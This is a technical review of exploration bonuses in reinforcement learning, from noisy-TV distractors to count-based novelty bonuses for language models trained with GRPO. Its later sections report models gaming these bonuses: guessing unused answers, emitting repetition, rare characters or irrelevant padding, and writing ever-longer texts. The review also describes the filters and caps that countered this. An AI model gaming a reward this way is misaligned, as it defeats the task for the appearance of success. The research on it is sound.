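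The proof that such a model can ignore noise rests on a cancellation. Split each observation x into a part s that the agent controls and a noise part e. If the noise evolves by itself, the probability of observing x′ some steps after action a is

P(x′ | x, a) = P(image x′ | s′, e′) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e)

To infer the action, one compares this product across values of a. The first and third factors are the same for every action, so they cancel, and the best guess depends only on s and s′. If the agent has a remote control, the third factor becomes P(e′ | e, a), which no longer cancels, so the best guess also depends on the picture.

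The guarantee also assumes that the number of controllable states is finite, that movement between them is deterministic, and that the agent can get from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps. *Sensorimotor World Models* adds that k must range up to at least that number. These conditions exclude continuous control and robots that can break or get stuck permanently. A television with a button also violates the guarantee's assumptions. If the picture counts as noise, the noise depends on the agent's actions. If it counts as part of the controllable state, that state changes randomly, and endless pictures make the number of states practically infinite.

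The agent that collects the data must also ignore the noise when it chooses actions, and a curious agent might not. If a bonus teaches it to press a button whenever certain pictures appear, its actions become correlated with the pictures. This correlation can lead the embedding to keep information about the pictures even if they change on their own. AC-State avoids this by acting at random or by planning with its learned codes.

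The planning version is a form of count-based exploration. It counts the transitions between codes, picks a rarely seen code that it can reach, and plans a route to it. In one maze, a third of the actions sent the agent back to the top left corner. The planner reached every part of this maze, which random actions failed to explore. The distractors in the paper's experiments include a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys behind the robot arm, and other agents in neighbouring mazes, none of which respond to the agent's actions.

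The bottleneck might help against a remote control in practice, even though the theory doesn't cover it. An exact bottleneck would give every picture its own code, because merging any two makes the prediction slightly worse. But the trained version is also penalized for the amount of information in its codes. Going from 10 codes to 100 improves the prediction by 0.2 bits and makes each code about 3.3 bits longer, so training with a penalty of ordinary strength would probably settle on a small number of codes. This is a calculation, and nobody seems to have tested it with a noisy television.

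### Few tests include a count

Experiments with triggered noise mostly compare a new method with older forms of curiosity. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) tested a corrected form of prediction-error curiosity in a small maze and on Atari games. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared RND with an agent that always heads for one fixed goal. The noise in that study is tied to a location, so the agent can trigger it only by going there. Of the four studies, only those by Joseph and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues include episodic bonuses.

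| Study | What sets off the noise | Count-based or episodic bonuses in the noisy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and colleagues | Doing nothing adds a layer of random pixels | None |
| Hou and colleagues | An idle or extra action shows a random image or observation | ETD and EME |
| Bastankhah and colleagues | Being in one particular room | None |
| Joseph and colleagues | Certain actions recolour part of the scene | E3B, alone and multiplied by a lifelong bonus |

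The table does not include pseudo-counts, exact visit counts or NGU. Hou and colleagues ran their own reconstruction of NGU on Montezuma's Revenge, but without added noise, and it collected no reward in 50 million steps. This is weak evidence about NGU because the original agent trained on 35 billion frames.

### E3B with a floor that changes colour

The three noisy MiniGrid tasks of Joseph and colleagues are similar to the example with two actions. "Drop" only changes the colours, and other actions can leave the view unchanged, such as "toggle" with no door in front of the agent. An inverse dynamics model needs the colours to tell "drop" from these other actions.

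We can't conclude much from E3B's failure on these tasks alone, because it was also among the weakest methods without noise. Plan2Explore offers a better comparison. Its bonus is the disagreement between five models' predictions, and it still solved all three tasks with the noise. When Joseph and colleagues multiplied its bonus by E3B's, successes fell to nearly zero on all three. Without noise, the combined bonus also did worse than Plan2Explore's on two of the tasks, but successes did not collapse.

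The product of the models' disagreement and E3B's bonus can still reward noise. In principle, the disagreement about pure noise fades to zero, but real models never agree exactly, and E3B's bonus for noise barely falls within a 15-step imagined sequence. After 14 identical frames, the bonus for another one is about 0.07, whereas a frame of fresh noise in 256 dimensions still gets about 9.5. If the models disagree equally little about both, the product is more than 100 times larger for the noise. This might explain the collapse, but testing it directly would require recording how often the agent used "drop".

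Two noisy tasks with continuous actions turned out differently. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot explores a maze whose walls change colour whenever one component of the action exceeds a threshold. The product covered less of the maze than without noise, but still did better than Plan2Explore alone. E3B, RND and ICM stayed close to their starting area. Without noise, E3B and RND had also stalled early but ICM had not, so the noise stopped ICM.

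In the other task, a robot arm presses buttons on a puzzle board, and pressing the centre button recolours the arm. The product reached the highest coverage of all methods, even higher than without the noise. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The arm's movement already reveals the action, so an inverse dynamics model doesn't need the colour. That may be why the distractor did little harm, but it doesn't explain why coverage improved. ICM, which uses the same kind of embedding, got moderately worse.

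### Photographs in place of the view

Hou and colleagues tested two episodic bonuses, ETD and EME, against noise triggered by the agent's actions. ETD learns distances between states, measured in steps. EME rewards the difference between successive states according to a learned metric, and scales that reward up by a limited factor.

Hou and colleagues' first test has no agent and uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One transition always leads from a picture of a 0 back to the same picture, and the other leads from a 1 to a random picture of a digit between 2 and 9. ETD's bonus remained higher for the random transition throughout. The bonus from their own method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 steps.

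They then used a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 possible states. In the version with triggered noise, the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. ETD had the best coverage without noise, at 1,276 states. LPM had the best coverage with the photographs, at 1,340, and when one wall showed noise the agent couldn't control, at 1,434. Every other method lost coverage in the noisy versions, especially with the photographs. Going by the published averages, LPM reached only about 1,269 states without noise, fewer than in either noisy version. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so differences of this size are probably due to chance.

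ICM was among the methods that lost coverage, although its inverse model needed only one code for all photographs. The loss doesn't prove that its embedding distinguished between photographs, because the return to the normal view can also produce prediction error. ICM has to predict what comes after a photograph, and a photograph doesn't show where in the maze the agent is.

The third test used the simulated car on a hill. The agent observes only two numbers, the car's position and velocity, and the noisy action replaces both with random values. An embedding can't discard the noise without also discarding the car's state, because both arrive through the same two numbers. Coverage is the share of 100 regions that the agent visited, averaged over five runs.

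| Bonus | Without noise | With the noisy action |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| ETD | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Curiosity with inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

ETD lost about a third of its coverage, far less than inverse-dynamics curiosity did. EME lost almost two thirds. In the Atari game Space Invaders, EME had the best score without noise but scored zero when the idle actions triggered photographs. Knowing that a bonus is episodic is evidently not enough to predict how well it resists triggered noise.

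Each of these images disappears at the next ordinary action, which brings back the real view. An image therefore can't make a whole corridor look new, and a distance network can't use it to tell how much time has passed. A television that stays on its new channel could be harder for episodic bonuses than these tests were.

### Rewarding improvement

Learning progress, information gain and hindsight can each remove the noise from the bonus itself, so the embedding does not need to filter it out.

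LPM uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation. An error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

bonus = expected log error before the update − log error now

The best prediction of random pixels is off by about the same amount every time. The model's error is therefore equal on average before and after an update, and the bonus averages zero, whether or not the agent's own actions trigger the noise. If the agent is learning how a door works and the model's error halves, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69.

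Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, which measures how far new data shift the model's beliefs about its parameters, and that the bonus is zero when there is nothing to learn. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed noise. It also requires the bonus to use the expected earlier error, because a comparison with one particular earlier model can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something.

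The tradeoff is that LPM needs a dynamics model that improves. If the model is too small to learn a place, or learns too slowly, the agent gets no more bonus there than it would for watching static. The formula also suggests a problem on the first visit. The error model has not been trained on the new place, so it may predict a small error, as in familiar places. If it predicts 0.1 and the actual error is 1, the bonus is log 0.1 − log 1 = −2.3, which penalizes the agent for finding somewhere new. The bonus can become positive only after the next update. LPM's coverage with the car was also lower than that of the other four methods in the table when there was no noise, which may be part of the same tradeoff.

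### Rewarding disagreement that is new

CIG, the method of Joseph and colleagues, estimates information gain from the disagreement between five models. It resembles Plan2Explore, but it also takes into account what the current imagined sequence already contains:

bonus = log(D + v − R)

D is the disagreement about the current step, and R is the part of D that earlier steps in the sequence already account for. v, an estimate of the noise, sets a lower limit.

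Suppose D is 9 and v is 1. The first such step earns log 10, or 2.3. If the agent plans to repeat the same step, R removes most of the disagreement, and the second and third steps earn 0.64 and 0.39. After n repetitions, the remaining disagreement is 9/(1 + 9n), or roughly 1/n. CIG therefore includes something much like an episodic visit count, but it counts only where the models still disagree. If all five models have learned a television's average output, D is zero there, and the bonus is log 1 = 0 from the first step.

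On a MiniGrid task with seven rooms and no noise, CIG succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. It also beat Plan2Explore on all three noisy MiniGrid tasks.

CIG needs a learned model of the world and five predictors that agree about noise but not about anything they haven't learned yet. The predictors need training before they agree about noise, so a television can still attract the agent early on. CIG also uses one value of v for the whole environment, so a very noisy television would raise v everywhere and make small disagreements elsewhere harder to detect. The computation needed for R grows with the cube of the sequence length. A 500-step episode would need about 37,000 times as much computation as a 15-step sequence, and Joseph and colleagues say that this may make long episodes impractical.

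CIG is robust to noise, but it isn't always the best explorer. In a maze with hidden keys and blocked doors, without noise, an agent rewarded for reaching states far from their nearest neighbours succeeded about twice as often as one using CIG. With noise, its successes fell to nearly zero. It still visited the widest range of cells per episode, so wide coverage alone did not solve the task.

### Predicting in hindsight

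Jarrett and colleagues keep prediction error but let the model use information from after the event. In their example, someone who bets that a die will land on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can conclude afterwards that the die showed one to five. Given that fact, anyone who understands the game would expect the loss.

In the method, one network looks at the current state x, the action a and the outcome x′, and produces a vector z. A second network has to reconstruct the outcome from x, a and z. The bonus is

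bonus = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + dependence of z on x and a

where λ sets the balance. At a television, z can hold the random picture, and the reconstruction error goes to zero. The second term prevents cheating. Without it, z could simply copy every outcome, and then nothing would ever be surprising. Since z must not depend on the state or the action, it can carry only what they don't determine. In a new room, the layout behind a door does depend on where the agent is, so z can't hold it for free and the agent still earns a bonus.

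Noise that an action triggers seems to break this rule, because the random pixels appear only after that action. The rule still holds if z contains a random pattern at every step and the second network uses it only when the agent takes that action. By a standard result, any environment can be described this way.

The researchers added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts its own learned embeddings of future observations. Their maze has four moving blocks with a marker behind each, and the agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. In one version, doing nothing covers the agent's view with random pixels. BYOL-Explore immediately got stuck repeating that action. RND did much worse than before, even though it doesn't predict the future. With hindsight, BYOL-Explore explored as well as it did without noise.

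RND had performed better when the noise appeared by itself on a quarter of all frames. Jarrett and colleagues explain that the agent was then sure to see the real maze three quarters of the time. When an action produces the noise, the agent can choose to see almost nothing else. A bonus that is only weakened by uncontrolled noise can therefore fail much more seriously when the agent can trigger the noise.

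Hindsight also helped with the natural traps of Bank Heist. In Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated actions, the agent with hindsight found most of the rooms from the bonus alone, while plain BYOL-Explore made almost no progress. Without the repeated actions, the two did equally well. Each result comes from three runs.

The method needs two more networks than ordinary curiosity. One produces z, and the other, the critic, estimates how much z depends on the state and action. The critic trains against the rest of the system. If it is too weak, z can contain predictable information and hide real discoveries. The guarantee that the bonus disappears for noise assumes that the networks can represent the environment exactly and that z is large enough to hold whatever the television shows.

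### Exploring towards a goal

The agent that Bastankhah and colleagues studied has no novelty bonus. It receives one goal observation and learns embeddings in which an action scores highly if it tends to lead to a given later state. It then chooses the actions with the highest score for the goal. At the start of training, almost every state resembles the goal. Visiting a state without then reaching the goal reduces that state's resemblance to it, so the agent moves on to states it hasn't ruled out.

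The researchers compared it, in a four-room maze, with an agent that used RND and a reward for reaching the goal. In one room, the observation included an extra number that changed randomly at every step. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as the goal-directed agent, and still did so after finding the goal.

Coverage shows a similar pattern. The maze has 121 cells, 25 of them in the noisy room. Dividing the random number into 11 levels turns those 25 cells into 275, for a total of 371. The RND agent visited 91% of the total, or about 338. Only 96 cells are outside the noisy room, so at least 242 of the cells it visited were inside. The goal-directed agent visited 36% of the total, or about 134. However, the noise mainly slowed RND down. Its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent.

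A second experiment involves no randomness but is more relevant to an agent's own actions. The researchers added a third dimension that was irrelevant to the goal but that the agent could move along freely. RND covered 65% of the resulting 1,331 cells, and the goal-directed agent covered 40%. An inverse dynamics embedding would have to keep this dimension, because it keeps what the agent can control, which may have no bearing on the task. A count-based bonus on that embedding would therefore reward the agent for exploring every level.

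The goal-directed agent avoids some of this waste because someone has told it what to look for. Bastankhah and colleagues gave a simplified version of the agent, without neural networks, a goal that didn't exist. It explored the whole maze, ruled out every state, and then wandered at random.

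## Can counts guide a language model when almost every text it writes is new?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. While it works on a maths problem, it reads only the problem and the text it has already written. All the variety in its observations therefore comes from its own actions, as with a television that changes only when the agent presses a button. Since 2025, several groups have tried to give such models a novelty bonus, and each has had to decide which texts to count as the same.

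### How training narrows a model's answers

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes a group of answers to a question, a program checks each final result, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most of the studies below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each answer a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

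Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, much as an agent learns nothing from the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge if it never finds the key.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that exploration in this loop comes mainly from randomness in the choice of tokens. Training tends to reduce that randomness. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that maximising the average reward can produce a model that puts most of its probability on a single output. Researchers measure this loss of diversity with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Training usually raises pass@1, but for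 large k it can lower pass@k below that of the original model.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that the loss begins during training. The model in training eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the original model, given the same number of attempts. Its answers also became less varied on questions it had never solved. Those questions gave it nothing to learn from, so the narrowing had apparently spread from the questions it had solved.

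### One hundred solutions to one problem

An exact count of texts can't counter this. If a solution has 20 places where either of two wordings would do, the model can write it in 2²⁰ (about a million) ways. Rewording doesn't lower the reward, because the program checks only the final result.

Prediction error doesn't help here either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Count Counts* that in a self-contained task such as maths, the next state is always known because it is the old text plus the chosen token. A growing text is therefore predictable even though it is never the same twice.

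Suppose a model writes 100 differently worded solutions to an equation, all with the final answer 12. If each distinct string counts as a separate state, every solution earns a bonus of 1, for a total of 100. If all solutions with the same final answer count as one state, the nth solution earns 1/√n, so the hundredth earns 0.1 and the total is about 18.6.

The second count ignores wording, but it also ignores differences in method. If 90 of the solutions use the quadratic formula and 10 use factorisation, the rarer method earns no extra bonus, even though it might be the one that works on the next problem. But if a 101st solution uses the quadratic formula, makes a mistake in the last line and answers 13, it counts as a new state and earns a bonus of 1.

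Counting by method lies between the two. The ninetieth use of the formula would get a bonus of about 0.11, and the tenth factorisation about 0.32. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) works at this level, using a second language model to sort solutions by their main idea. That model is instructed to ignore variable names, rearranged algebra and verbosity. Correct solutions from small groups then get more weight in training. Padding or paraphrasing a solution adds no weight as long as the second model still puts it in the same group.

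### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues count answers. Their bonus for answer a to question x is

bonus = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

where N is how often the model has given that answer to that question during training. Two answers count as the same if they are mathematically equivalent. The original models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many attempts, so the table of counts stays small.

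With this bonus alone, the models solved more training questions but did not consistently do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers caused this. The square root suits rewards that vary between visits, but here one check is enough to tell whether an answer is wrong. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the signal is positive for answers the model has given fewer than four times and negative for those it has given more than four times.

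A second variant ignores history and penalises an answer for each copy of it in the current batch. The two variants correspond roughly to lifelong and episodic novelty. A model rewarded for historically rare answers could fill a batch with copies of one rare answer, while a model penalised only for repetition within a batch could give the same eight different answers in every batch.

The table shows average results on four sets of competition problems at the end of training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base were trained on 3,840 maths questions, with three runs per method.

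| Training | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@32 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| With count bonus | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| With count bonus minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| With batch penalty | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

Part of the improvement for Llama comes from avoiding a late decline. Plain GRPO's pass@32 peaked at 47.4% during training, higher than any of the final scores.

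A model can't earn this bonus by padding or paraphrasing, because the final answer stays the same, but it can earn it by guessing. The supply of possible numbers is unlimited, and the figure of 50 answers comes from models that weren't rewarded for new ones. Song and colleagues call this bonus hacking, and to prevent it they leave the tokens of the final answer out of the update. The model then can't directly learn to write an unused number, though it could still learn reasoning that leads to one. They don't report a comparison with training that includes those tokens.

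Their theory also shows when counting answers should help. It groups possible chains of reasoning by the answer they lead to. If learning about one chain reveals nothing about others with the same answer, the search can take as long as trying every chain. If seeing one chain identifies all the others with the same answer, the difficulty of the search depends on the number of answers instead. A real model presumably falls between these cases.

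### An ellipse around hidden states

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) compares whole answers using the model's hidden states, the vectors from which it computes each next token. The method, RepExp, averages these vectors over an answer and compresses the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. It then applies E3B's elliptical bonus, hᵀC⁻¹h, which Henaff and colleagues call a continuous analogue of a count. RepExp computes C from the whole group of answers, including the one being scored, which keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. It starts a new C for every batch and adds the bonus to the reward of every answer, right or wrong.

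Eight identical answers earn about 1/8 each. To see what paraphrases would earn, suppose that the vectors of eight answers share a large common part, and that each also has a part of its own, with squared length v, at right angles to the rest. The bonus is then about

1/8 + (7/8) × v/(v + λ)

If the wording barely affects the hidden states, v is close to zero and the bonus stays near 0.13. The bonus rises to 0.56 when v equals λ, the constant in C, and to 0.92 when v is ten times λ. The 512 dimensions are more than enough for eight separate directions. Nothing trains the hidden states to ignore wording, and they must contain some information about it because the model uses them to choose words. Averaging over the answer may reduce some of the differences.

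Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of maths problems. The model trained with the bonus matched GRPO's pass@256 with 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, it needed 80 attempts. It did slightly worse than GRPO at low k, so the benefit comes from more varied answers rather than from greater accuracy on a single attempt.

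A separate experiment suggests that incoherent text can earn the bonus. The researchers used the same measure, without training the model, to choose varied answers from a large pool, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, this beat random choice with every method of generating the pool except a high sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The researchers suspect that the less coherent answers looked novel without being correct. The results also depended on which model supplied the hidden states. The strongest models almost always benefited, while one with half a billion parameters sometimes did worse than with random choice.

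### Coin flips for every token

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) had already used the coin-flip network of Lobel and colleagues to estimate counts for pairs of prompts and responses. Zhang and colleagues apply one at every token. Their method, MERCI, runs the text through a second copy of the language model, and the coin-flip network f reads that copy's hidden state sᵢ at each token i. With 20 coins per visit, the bonus is

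bonus = √( (1/l) × Σ ‖f(sᵢ)‖²/20 )

where l is the length of the text and the sum covers only the tokens that pass three filters. The first filter keeps the tokens with the highest bonuses, 30% of them in the maths experiments. The second drops isolated spikes. The third removes content unrelated to the problem, such as meaningless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters that the model produces only to collect the bonus.

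Zhang and colleagues tested this last filter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured the average accuracy of single answers on six maths benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5% |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2% |
| GRPO with MERCI, without the filter for unrelated content | 38.9% |

So without the filter, the bonus did more harm than good, which is strong evidence that a pseudo-count bonus can reward meaningless variation. The method therefore relies on someone to decide what is irrelevant to each task, much as E3B relied on a person to remove useless actions in MiniHack.

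The improvement in pass@k over GRPO came entirely from two AIME exams, where the model solved 42 of 60 problems instead of 38 when given 256 attempts at each. Pass@k hardly changed on the other four benchmarks combined. In a second task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to write database queries, and the bonus raised its accuracy on unfamiliar databases from 74.7% to 78.0%. But the original model had solved 94.6% of those tasks within 16 attempts. That fell to 82.9% after GRPO and to 85.6% after GRPO with the bonus, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

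MERCI also caps the bonus, so that it can raise a positive advantage by at most half and remove at most half of a negative one. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, a wrong answer could rise only from −0.58 to −0.29, so training would still discourage it however novel it was. A correct answer could rise from 1.73 to 2.60, so the model could still benefit from adding unnecessary novelty to correct answers.

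*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses learned pseudo-counts to guide a search through partial solutions and to choose what to train on. It averages the pseudo-counts along each finished solution and selects the solutions with the lowest averages. On its own, this rule would also favour gibberish that the model has rarely produced.

### Padding a correct answer

Giving the novelty bonus only to correct answers is a simpler safeguard. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* with two measures of novelty within a group of answers. One is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer in the group. The other is how little an answer's wording overlaps with that of the others, so by design a paraphrase can earn the bonus. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.7 with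 a version of GRPO to 43.0 with the formula measure and 42.3 with the wording measure.

Hu and colleagues' bonus can change which answer gets the most reward, although they offer a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. By their formula, the bonuses over a whole answer add up to a multiple of that answer's novelty score, which differs between answers. They expected the model might exploit the bonus, so they also capped it, reduced its weight over time and restricted it to correct answers.

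When the bonus went to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the model wrote longer and longer texts and its test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Restricting the bonus to correct answers avoided both problems.

That rule doesn't prevent every kind of padding. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded groups of answers whose embeddings span a large volume. When a program checked only the final result of school maths problems, the model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it finished a sum about coins and then started an unrelated problem about powers of 5. Such an answer is still correct, so it would qualify for the bonus.

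Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between question and answer, but the model then added text that was only superficially related. For example, after working out how long Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, it also calculated how long he walks the dog. The padding stopped when a reward model, a network trained to judge quality, scored the whole response. With that reward, the share of problems solved within ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same.

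*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with a capped bonus. The bonus measures how unlikely an answer's most unexpected tokens are under a frozen copy of the model. Because only those tokens count, a few odd words in a correct solution could raise the bonus. The frozen copy is never updated, so the bonus for those words doesn't shrink with repetition as a count-based bonus would. The cap limits how much the model can gain this way.

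If only correct answers can earn a bonus, the model gets no guidance towards its first success on a hard question when every answer in the group is wrong. MERCI's limit has the same effect, because half of a zero advantage is zero. RepExp still rewards novelty in such a group, but the answers' rewards then differ only in the bonus. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so even tiny differences in the bonus would produce full-sized advantages, and an incoherent answer could be strongly reinforced.

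Song and colleagues' answer counts also work when every answer is wrong. The team tested this with Llama on 996 questions that the original model had failed in all 512 attempts. The model solved more of these questions during training with the count bonus minus a constant, or with the batch penalty, than with plain GRPO. Neither form of training on these questions meaningfully improved its results on the test problems.
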